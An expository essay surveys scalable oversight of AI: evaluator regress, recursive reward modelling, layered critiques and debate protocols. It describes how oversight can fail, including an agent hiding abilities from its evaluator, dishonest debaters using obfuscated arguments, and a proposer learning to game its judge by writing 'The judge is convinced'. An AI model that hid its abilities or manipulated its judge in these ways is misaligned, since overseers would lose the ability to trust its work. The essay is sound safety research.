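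It may work better for the judge to assess only the claims in the paper that don't depend on its own verdict, and leave the rest without a value. The model would have to recognise the dependent claims, however, and *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) reports that language models treat unresolved circular dependence as contradiction, which would put sentences like B in the same category as sentences like L.

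Abstaining also leads to a new version of the paradox. Suppose a judge should accept a paper if and only if everything in it is true, but may abstain when neither answer is consistent. The last line of an otherwise accurate paper reads "the judge will not accept this paper". If the judge abstains, the line is true, so the judge should have accepted, which would have made the line false. Logicians call this pattern *revenge*. A second judge, one level up, can report without contradiction that the first judge abstained and that the line was true, but this brings back the levels that Kripke seemed to have removed.

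Shared weights cause a different failure. Suppose one network writes a paper, reviews it and then grades the review, in three separate runs. If ranks are assigned to roles, this arrangement is fully stratified and no verdict depends on itself, but the network may miss the same mistake in every role. This matters even when several reviewers check each paper in turn and any of them can reject it. If three reviewers each miss a fifth of seriously flawed papers, fewer than 1% of those papers get through when the misses are independent, but 20% get through when the reviewers are copies that all miss the same ones.

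*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) nearly proposes stratification as the remedy. It treats a model's verdict and the output being judged as propositions of the same type, and calls the validation circular unless the system explicitly distinguishes the types. Explicit type distinctions would make a ranking easier to enforce, but they give the judge no new evidence.

The information a higher judge receives matters more than its rank. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when each supervisor in a stack receives only the text passed up by the one below, information about the original cannot increase from one level to the next. If the first reviewer's summary omits a flawed table, nobody above can find the flaw. The proof does not apply if a later judge opens the original paper or receives additional material, such as records of the searches behind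 it.

### The judge at the top

In any finite ranking, at least one judgement has no judge above it. Some critics think an unjudged top level is dangerous in itself, and people who accept one still need a reason to trust it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no finite tower of supervisors can provide a guarantee that an algorithm could certify, and applies this to debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. Whether the top supervisor will keep working correctly is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every question of that kind, and adding another supervisor only moves the question up a level. Undecidability only rules out a single method that works for all possible supervisors, so people may still be able to prove something about a particular supervisor, especially a simple one.

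*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a neighbouring part of logic to AI monitors. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Alan Turing responded by adding the statement of consistency as a new axiom, which gives a stronger system, and then repeating the step. Adding the axiom is mechanical, but no mechanical test can always determine which ways of continuing the series are valid. Li and colleagues see the same divide in oversight, where a rule-following monitor sometimes needs information that its rules and records cannot supply.

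Their formal argument is simpler and does not depend on Gödel. If two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system drifted from its goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict. It will therefore be wrong about one of them, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not fix this. For example, an invented reference in a paper can look exactly like a real one, and only a search of the literature can distinguish them. Li and colleagues use the term *anchor* for the point where such outside information enters.

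Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart anchors can be. If each step of a task has at least a 95% probability of being right, given that the earlier steps were right, then 13 steps in a row have at least a 51% probability of all being right. With 14 steps, the guaranteed probability falls below one half. The calculation was meant for an agent's working steps, but it also applies to a chain of verdicts, so even a finite chain can be too long to trust.

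Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a more detailed account of the regress of evaluators. The argument, published in October, runs as follows:

1. Every agent sorts its possible inputs into classes that it cannot tell apart. Mahran calls this sorting the agent's *partition*. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates.
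2. An agent's behaviour depends on an input only through its class. A judge therefore gives the same verdict on two papers that look the same to it, even if one is sound and the other flawed.
3. An agent at least as sharp as its evaluator can pass every test the evaluator can grade, provided each question has an acceptable answer, because it can always ignore the extra distinctions it draws.
4. A less sharp agent cannot invent distinctions. If two inputs look the same to it and no one answer is acceptable for both, it fails on at least one when the evaluator tries both.
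5. A pass on a suitable test of every input therefore sets a floor under what the agent can distinguish, but no ceiling.
6. The evaluator is an agent too. Certifying that its own distinctions are fine enough would take a sharper evaluator, about which the same question arises.

The regress must end if the number of possible inputs is finite, because each sharper evaluator distinguishes at least two inputs that the previous one could not, until one distinguishes them all. But the theory does not establish that any actual evaluator has reached that point, and an agent that had not reached it would have to certify the one that had. Asking the top evaluator which inputs it cannot tell apart does not help, since it would give the same report on any two such inputs.

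If a supervisor replies differently to two inputs that look identical to the agent it supervises, the agent learns that the supervisor can make a distinction it cannot. The agent still cannot tell whether the supervisor's replies are right.

Mahran's worked example has twenty possible inputs, each a solution with a final digit from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge that reads only the digit sorts them into ten classes, each containing a valid and a flawed solution. It cannot tell an examinee that reads the reasoning from one that does not if both give the same replies. With a second judge that reads only the reasoning, the two judges together can separate all twenty inputs. A panel can therefore make more distinctions than any of its members, but a new member adds to them only if it separates a pair of inputs that the others cannot, which repeated samples from one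 judge do not do. Anyone who knows how Mahran set up the example can see that the two judges separate every input, but the judges could not establish this by judging.

The rank condition does not solve this problem. It ensures that verdicts are grounded in Kripke's sense, because each chain of judgements ends in something other than a verdict, such as the digit on the page. Mahran, however, calls the regress ungrounded because nobody has certified the evaluator who reads the digit.

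None of this shows that the top judge is wrong. A judge that draws all the distinctions a task needs may be right every time, even if no one has certified it, and Mahran denies that the result implies scepticism about facts. The theory also concerns what an agent can tell apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence. For example, a program that copies its input back to the evaluator separates every input but may be unable to do anything else.

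The third step shows that a sharper agent could hide its abilities, but only if it knows how the evaluator perceives things. The theory does not establish that real models know this or would try to hide their abilities. It also assumes exact boundaries between classes, although real models are noisy, and its guarantees depend on trying every relevant input, which is rarely feasible. The theory does not cover debate, because the two agents argue in front of the judge and may point out distinctions that the judge would have missed alone.

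The most contestable step is the claim that only a sharper evaluator can certify an evaluator. Mahran defends it by arguing that any standard of adequacy would itself be a partition that some agent holds. But people can certify a small proof checker, like those used on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by reading its rules and working out what it will accept, without comparing its behaviour with a better checker's. They may make mistakes, so the regress continues in principle, but the remaining doubt is about a short program. A large neural network has no comparable set of rules to read.

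## Levels in recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling ranks judgements by the difficulty of the task. In the proposal by Leike and colleagues, a person first judges work simple enough to evaluate unaided, and those verdicts train agent 1. Agent 1 then helps the person judge agent 2, which does a harder task, and in general agent *k* − 1 helps the person judge agent *k*. The help might be a summary, background information, an interpretation of agent *k*'s internal workings, or an answer to a smaller part of the person's question. At every level, the person still gives the verdicts, which train the agent being judged through a reward model.

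Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling to a company in which managers, with help from other teams, rate only the people who report to them. The user instructs the chief executive, but also teaches the managers how to rate and the employees how to work. At higher levels, the user does a smaller share of the judging and leaves more of the detail to agents that have earned trust at lower levels.

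### A novel and its helpers

The main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Rating a draft means reading the whole book, which would make feedback slow and expensive. The person rating it therefore gets helpers that summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each helper deals with one aspect of the book and writes far less than a novelist does, and most educated people could do its job.

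A plot summary is still hard to check without reading the book, so the agent that writes it may need a helper too. A person can check a summary of one chapter by reading that chapter. An agent that has learned from these checks can write chapter summaries that help the person check the plot summary, which then helps the person judge the novel. Judging a chapter summary has rank 0, judging the plot summary has rank 1, and judging the novel has rank 2.

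For the procedure to scale, each helper's task has to be simpler than the task of the agent it helps to judge, and in a narrower domain. The chain of helpers therefore cannot loop back to an earlier agent, because no task is simpler than itself. As long as each step makes the task appreciably easier, the chain eventually reaches a task that a person can judge alone.

The ranks belong to tasks, so any model can take any role. One network could write the novel and also summarise its chapters, because judging a chapter summary doesn't depend on the judgement of the novel. Giving a task to a separate model doesn't guarantee that the task has a lower rank. If the helper rated the whole novel, the person would have to read the novel to check the rating, which they wanted to avoid.

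The example of the research paper and its reviewer fits the requirement less well. Leike and colleagues point out that peer reviewers routinely assess research, which suggests that reviewing is the easier job. But *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees separately reviewed the same tenth or so of the submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, give part of the reason. A reviewer can find a missing detail in the manuscript, but nobody can reliably judge a paper's novelty or future importance when the decision is due. A helper that checks whether the paper reports every experiment has an easier task than the paper's author, but one that predicts the paper's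 importance may not.

The division into smaller tasks must also cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the novel copies an existing book, the writing agent may learn to copy one. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a way to divide the evaluation while another looks for aspects the proposal leaves out. The work's real-world results could also provide feedback on the division.

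### Plans and objections

Leike and colleagues compare the levels to logical statements with alternating quantifiers, an idea they took from the debate proposal of Irving and colleagues. A quantifier tells how many things a statement covers: ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y". Ordinary reward modelling resembles ∃x φ(x), where the agent proposes some behaviour x and the person checks whether it meets the standard φ. The next level resembles

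$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

If x is a plan, y is an objection and φ(x, y) means "plan x survives objection y", then the statement ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) means that some plan survives every objection. No one can check every objection, but if a critic finds the strongest one, checking that one is enough, because a plan that survives it also survives the rest.

Suppose a town wants to spend less on its library:

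1. A planner agent proposes moving the library to a cheaper building.
2. A critic agent names the plan's largest weakness, that the reading room would be upstairs and the building has no lift.
3. The person looks at the floor plans and decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is.
4. With that finding in hand, the person accepts or rejects the plan.

If the final judgement is a plain yes or no, the rewards are opposed:

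| Participant | Sees | Produces | Earns a reward if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | the task | plan x | the plan passes |
| Critic | the task and x | objection y | the plan fails |
| Person | x, y and outside facts | a verdict on y, then a verdict on x | (no reward) |

The planner looks for an x that makes φ(x, y) true whatever y the critic picks, and the critic looks for a y that makes it false. The person can go beyond a true-or-false judgement and rate the critic's help separately, so that the critic gets some reward for pointing out a real but minor weakness.

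No verdict here is one of its own inputs. The verdict on the objection draws on the plan, the objection and the floor plans, and the verdict on the plan draws on all of these plus the verdict on the objection. Both agents then learn from the result, but their new weights affect only later plans and objections. (Ordering the tasks doesn't prevent a content loop in the plan's wording.) The critic also can't reject the plan by itself. Wang and colleagues recommend the same separation for peer review, where they think the writer of a critique shouldn't be able to turn it into a decision alone.

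If the person can't tell whether the objection is sound, another agent can try to answer it. The plan x now passes if every objection y has a good reply z. This gives the form ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z), and each further level adds a quantifier. The alternation matters because a helper that only wrote part of the plan would add a second ∃ directly after the first. Those two can be combined into a single ∃ over pairs, so the result is a longer plan. The comparison therefore suits critics better than the helper that summarises a novel.

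Leike and colleagues find the comparison encouraging because nearly every formal statement that mathematicians care about needs only finitely many alternating quantifiers. This suggests the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. However, "for every objection" assumes an ideal critic, and a trained critic offers only the worst flaw it can find, so a planner that becomes much better than its critic can get a bad plan approved.

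### The argument by induction

A proof by induction shows that something holds for the number 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next. It then holds for all of them. Leike and colleagues suggest a similar argument that every agent in the hierarchy is aligned, meaning that it behaves as the user intends. The argument needs three premises:

1. *A sound base.* The person can judge agent 1 unaided, and training on those verdicts produces an aligned agent.
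2. *A sound step.* If agent *k* − 1 is aligned, its help lets the person judge agent *k* well enough for training to produce an aligned agent again.
3. *Bounded error.* Small faults in one agent do not become steadily larger faults in later ones.

Ordinary induction has no need for the premise about error, because a number either has a property or lacks it. An agent can be slightly misaligned. Suppose each level adds a fault of size *d* and passes on *c* times the fault of the level before:

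$$e_k = c\,e_{k-1} + d$$

If d = 0.02 and the first agent's fault is also 0.02, the total never exceeds 0.04 when *c* = 0.5, but reaches about 0.52 by the tenth agent when *c* = 1.2. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate in this way. They thought that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, might dampen the errors, which here means lowering *c*.

So far the agents have learned one after another. Leike and colleagues say this is conceptually clearer, but that training them jointly may make more sense in practice. A critic that finishes training early has been trained only on older plans and may be useless on new ones. Reward models have a similar problem. In an Atari experiment that the proposal reproduces, a new agent trained against a frozen reward model got steadily higher scores from that model while its real game score collapsed.

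Joint training weakens the inductive step, which assumes that the helper is already aligned. A half-trained critic influences the planner, and the planner's output determines what the critic practises on. The person can still judge the bottom task unaided, so the base case may still hold. But the most one can hope to show is that the two agents become aligned together, and they might instead settle into a worse outcome. For example, the planner's plans might all share a flaw that the critic never mentions, so the critic is never rewarded for pointing it out and doesn't learn to look for it.

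The proposal also allows the agents to share parameters, which could make the bottom level less reliable. The person may have checked that the network writes sound objections, but training it to write better plans changes the weights it uses to write objections. Someone would have to keep checking its work on the bottom task even after it had seemed reliable.

If the agents are copies of one another, the premise most at risk is bounded error. Copies tend to miss the same flaws, so the methods meant to reduce errors could stop working. But copies also have an advantage, since a critic with the planner's abilities is less likely to fall far behind it.

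None of these changes makes a verdict one of its own inputs. They keep the order of tasks but remove reasons for trusting the helpers. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a system that goes far in this direction, using one network to divide up tasks, solve the parts and evaluate the solutions. Its evaluations are still tied to something outside the network, because the network learns to write its scoring rubrics by comparison with verified outcomes.

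*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a related chain of oversight is to succeed. At each step, a weaker, trusted model tries to catch a stronger one that is trying to get past it. If the weaker model wins, the stronger one becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply, as in Li and colleagues' calculation for a chain of verdicts.

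Adding levels makes each step up in ability smaller but creates more steps that can fail. Engels and colleagues use Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a model of equal ability because catching is easier than evading. With a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind and has a 9% chance of success. With four equal steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each one, so each step has a 76% chance of success and the whole chain has a 33% chance. With eight, the chance per step rises to 85%, but the chance for the whole chain falls to 27%. If the overseer has no advantage over a model of equal ability, a single step works best.

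Engels and colleagues also had language models play four oversight games and estimated the best chance of successful oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability. It was 9.4% for a simulated AI escape, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, 13.5% for the party game Mafia and 51.7% for debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. These figures are low for a safety method, but they come from simple games in which models were told to act as adversaries, and recursive reward modelling is meant to train agents that are not adversaries. The calculation also treats the steps in a chain of oversight as independent, although errors in a real chain could compound or cancel.

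### How much critics help

Leike saw an early experiment with self-critiquing models as encouraging for the proposal. In a later essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he notes that the critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided, even though the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. The critic is meant to help people find flaws, but finding more of them doesn't guarantee better verdicts, because the person still has to tell which flaws are real and which matter.

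More recent critics also find problems that people miss. In the comparison of reviews of *Nature*-family papers, 26% of the issues that AI reviewers raised did not appear in the human reviews, but the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer and often exaggerated minor problems. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people involved in the AAAI-26 conference, which tested AI reviews alongside human ones. Among committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. These responses are opinions about usefulness and don't measure whether the conference made better decisions.

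In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared verdicts from people and an AI fact-checker on the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

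The researchers then tried nine forms of AI help on the difficult sentences. Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. These results fit the requirement that a helper do a narrower task than the judge, since finding a relevant quotation is narrower than deciding whether a sentence is true.

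With the quotations and several ratings per sentence, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because in a later round more experienced people reached 90.3% without help. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and help that included the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Help that suits novice judges may therefore hinder experienced ones, and Jain and colleagues call the benefit a "moving target".

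### Critiques of critiques

These tests add one layer of help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether further layers make judging easier still. They recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions. At the lowest level, a person answers a question and explains their reasoning. A critic reads two such answers and gives a third. The next judge reads two critiques as well as the original answers, and the one after that reads two critiques of critiques. Everyone answers the original question, so accuracy can be compared across levels.

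The table gives the percentage of correct human answers. People wrote the lower levels in the first two rows. In the other rows, which used harder questions, a single Qwen model wrote both the answers and the critiques, and people judged only the last level.

| Author of the lower levels | Subject | No help | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
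| People | English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| People | Maths | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

When people judged people, each level helped but also added work. It is fairer to compare one critique of critiques with a majority vote of three ordinary critiques, which takes about the same total effort. The critique of critiques matched or beat the vote on all five tests that included this level, but on three of them its lead was less than one question out of 64. The extra level seems to help a little, and much of the raw improvement comes from having more people look at the question.

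When people judged Qwen's work, the first level of judging gave much better results than answering alone. People were also more accurate than the material they judged in 10 of 12 comparisons. But in three of the four set-ups, judging critiques of critiques gave worse results than judging critiques. If each of these scores is also based on 64 questions, the three declines were one to three questions each and the one improvement was five. These differences are too small to show that a third level does harm, and they give no good reason to add one.

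In the last experiments, one model filled every role, with no people involved. Across the full question sets, the models' critiques and higher-order critiques mostly failed to improve on their first answers. They did help on a subset of questions that the model usually got wrong. Gemma 2 9B's score on hard mathematics problems, for instance, rose from 22.8% to 26.1% with critiques, then to 26.9% and 27.3% at the next two levels. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, its score rose from 24.7% to 40.0% with one layer of critique, then fell to 34.7% with the second. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and part of that may be an artefact, since the questions were chosen for their poor first answers and scores on them could improve by chance.

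Wen, Lou and colleagues also sorted the results by whether the two inputs to a judge were right. When only one was right, the models chose correctly about half the time, and going up a level made little consistent difference. When both were wrong, deeper judges almost never recovered the right answer with the same model at every level, even though they had more text to read. Gemma recovered it in 13.6% of cases at the first level of critique, 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third. Qwen2.5-14B did so in between 1% and 2% of cases at every level.

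## Levels in debate

Recursive debate narrows the subject at each level, and the judge decides only the last and smallest claim, whereas critiques of critiques give the judge more to read at every level. In the form that Irving and colleagues analysed, one model, the *proposer*, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. Another, the *critic*, picks a subclaim it considers false. The proposer splits that subclaim in turn, and the two continue until they disagree about something simple enough to judge directly.

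### One path through an argument

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose the proposer claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. It must then give a count for each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is wrong.

| Round | Range in dispute | Proposer's counts for the halves | True counts | Half the critic picks |
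|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The proposer now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can see is false because 15 = 3 × 5. Apart from checking the additions, the judge has tested only one number. A dispute about the million or so numbers below 2²⁰ would take only 20 rounds and end in the same kind of test.

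Each claim's rank depends on its depth in the debate. The claim about 15 has rank 0, the claim about 14 and 15 has rank 1, and the original claim has rank 4, so each judgement draws only on judgements of lower rank. The chain ends with the human judge, whom the theory treats as an oracle that can answer any sufficiently small question correctly. Irving and colleagues favour using one network for both debaters, because a proposer much stronger than its critic could tell lies that the critic cannot refute. This creates no loop, since neither debater gives the verdict.

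If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though perhaps only over an extremely long time.

A real debate needs a rule that makes its levels end, because an argument in ordinary language may never run out the way a range of numbers does when it is repeatedly halved. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. One problem was that a dishonest debater could keep steering the debate back to the same question, so that it never reached a claim the judge could decide. Their remedy was to deduct a little from a debater's score for choosing where to go next, and to end the debate when neither debater would accept the deduction.

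### Flaws that nobody can find

The critic in the prime-counting example always knew which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate, which they called an *obfuscated argument*. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number that quick tests show is not prime but no known method can factor in a practical time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this with the subclaims that it has none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but a reliable way to tell which one to attack could also be used to find the factors.

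A dishonest debater's general method for defending a false claim F is to pick a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, whether or not A is true. The debater can split each of these claims the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false. A critic choosing at random would pick the false one about once in a thousand debates.

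Each of those claims has a rank, and the oracle would judge them all correctly. The debate still fails because it follows only one path, and almost every path ends at a true claim.

An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one to the judge, since both may be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments about physics problems. In these, the debaters' largest disagreement over a final claim was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the right side. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. This requires the argument to be either small or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

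*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by giving up recursion. The honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of work, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, they would have to document why every part of the code works.

### An estimator that scores itself

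Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer ask the critic to find the flaw. (The protocol dates from 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.) The critic becomes an *estimator*, which says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The proposer, now called the *prover*, has to find a fault in those numbers. A round goes as follows:

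1. The estimator has already given a probability for the claim in dispute.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol draws an answer for each subclaim at random from these probabilities, and works out whether the disputed claim would then be true (1) or false (0).
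5. The prover earns the gap between this result and the earlier probability if it named the right direction, and loses the same amount if it named the wrong one. The estimator's score is the reverse.
6. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round, which tests the estimator's probability for that subclaim.

In the last round, a human verdict replaces the random draw.

In every round but the last, the estimator supplies both the probability being tested and the probabilities used to test it. Without the last round, these tests would be meaningless, because an estimator could give false but consistent probabilities forever and, on average, lose nothing. The last round prevents this circularity, because each earlier estimate is checked against later ones and the final estimate is checked against the oracle.

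Suppose a claim is true and the estimator gives it a probability of 0.4, an error of 0.6. If the estimator gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, the draw is 1 and the prover earns 0.6. The estimator can avoid that loss by adjusting the subclaim probabilities to imply 0.4 as well, but then some of them must be wrong, and a prover that knows the answers will pursue the least accurate one.

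The error could still shrink as it moves down, because tiny errors in a hundred subclaims might produce a large error in the claim that depends on them. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments, in which errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. With ρ = 4, an error of 0.6 in the claim requires an error of at least 0.15 in some subclaim. Each round's rewards are ρ times those of the round before, so an error of 0.15 in the next round is penalized as much as one of 0.6 in this round, and the estimator gains nothing by putting off the correction.

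A prover gains little from obfuscation under these rules. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being the false one. The prover will usually pick a true one, and the estimator's probability for it will be off by only 0.1. If the prover uses the same tactic again a round later, the error is about 0.01.

The protocol favors rejection, so a prover with only unstable arguments will tend to lose even when its claim is true. The proof shows that a winning estimator exists, but nobody could run the procedure that constructs it, because that procedure uses the true answers. The proven upper bound on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the protocol using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They describe misaligned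 incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Arguments that survive a spot check

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues) introduced a protocol in which the critic again chooses the subclaim, but at random. The proposer answers each subclaim, and the answers must combine to support its claim. The critic can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims. Otherwise, it draws one subclaim for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the human judge decides the remaining claim.

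Li, Xun and colleagues imagine an AI agent defending a statistical assumption in a piece of social science. Both sides agree that the assumption is justified if a majority of the papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says that 66 of them, or two thirds, do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 must be lies. A paper drawn at random from the 66 then exposes a lie with a chance of at least 17/66, or about 26%. For any number of papers, the lies must make up at least a sixth of the total, and the critic draws from two thirds of it, so the chance is at least

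$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The *fractional block sensitivity* of this argument is the inverse of that chance, 4. In general, each subclaim gets a weight, and the weights in any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. If the critic picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, the chance of picking a lie is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

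If the proposer had said that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could decide the result. The critic's chance would fall to 1 in 50, and the sensitivity would be 50. A claim that needs all 99 subclaims to be true has a sensitivity of 99. The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 takes this form when the debater divides the possible factors into many intervals, because every interval must be free of factors. The critic can therefore get the argument rejected without knowing where a factor lies.

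Debate's advantage over a full check grows with depth. In a debate with three rounds and 99 subclaims in each, a full check would cover 99³ = 970,299 final claims. With a sensitivity of 4, one debate has at least a 1/4³ (1 in 64) chance of exposing a false claim. An honest proposer with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to identify a liar, and about 300 debates will produce one with 99% probability.

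The two protocols accept the same class of stable arguments, because the stability of prover-estimator debate turns out to be the same quantity as sensitivity. They offer different guarantees:

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | the prover | the critic, at random |
| What the critic must work out | believable probabilities for the subclaims | how the conclusion depends on the subclaims |
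| Where the guarantee holds | on average over many questions | on every question |
| How to beat a dishonest proposer | depends on the proposer's strategy | the same method against any strategy |

In theory, training with prover-estimator debate should make the prover honest on all but a small share of questions, some of which it may still lie about successfully. Under the newer protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li, Xun and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

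They also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgement is through verdicts. With a sensitivity of 4 in each of three rounds, a protocol needs at least 52 verdicts to be right 90% of the time.

Both protocols reject sound arguments that depend on every step, including most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

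### A model in place of the oracle

All of these results assume that the last verdict is correct. If the judge gets 1% of final claims wrong at random, an honest proposer will lose about three debates in 300, so one loss no longer proves a lie. A liar would lose about eight, still noticeably more. After five rounds, though, a single debate might expose a lie only once in 1,024 times, far less often than the judge makes mistakes. More debates can average out random mistakes, but not mistakes that the debaters have learned to predict.

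People cannot judge millions of training debates, so the judge is usually a model, which allows self-grading in several ways. One is that the judge may have the same weights as the debaters. The judge still ranks above the debaters, but the critic and the judge may miss the same flaw. Developers have a reason to accept this risk. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) suggests that laboratories may want their most capable models as judges, and those are likely to be closely related to the models in training.

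A judge can also learn from debates it decided itself. Irving and colleagues meant their model judge to learn from human verdicts, and developers could check it by showing the same debates to people. If it learned from its own verdicts instead, any bias the debaters had exploited would pass into its training data. Irving and colleagues also warned that training the judge together with the debaters would be a poor test of debate, because that training would require knowing the truth that debate is supposed to uncover.

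The strict kind of loop appears if debaters argue about how the judge will rule. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is whoever said the "most useful true thing". Under that instruction, the claim "the judge will decide for me" creates a content loop, like the report that predicts its own acceptance. Debaters can discuss the state of the debate without creating such a loop. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer the claims so far support. This question ranks below the final verdict as long as it covers only those claims.

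In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw such remarks emerge in training. Without a critic, their proposer learned to impersonate the judge or an opponent in its solutions to maths problems. It did so in about 90% of cases 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60%. With a weaker judge, it wrote lines such as "The judge is convinced". The judge was told to consider only whether the final answer was correct, so the remark could not make itself true, and any effect it had was through persuasion. In debates with the stronger judge, a critic replied to each solution, and the proposer did not show this behaviour late in training.

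### Debaters and judges from the same family

The first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, used a small image classifier as the judge. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the dishonest debater had to name a digit in advance, and to 74.4% if it could change its answer. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge. The dishonest debater's wins mostly involved 8s and 9s, where the judge was easiest to fool.

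Early results with language models were uneven. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had success on reading comprehension in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Another 2024 study, led by Kenton, got mixed results when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. More recently, researchers have mostly studied whether training through debate improves the proposer's answers.

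In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to play both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model of the same family, and its weights stayed fixed. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the test problems. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% when the rewards came from the correct answers. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but its effect after the peak was more important. Accuracy held up with a critic, whereas without one it fell while the judge's scores kept rising.

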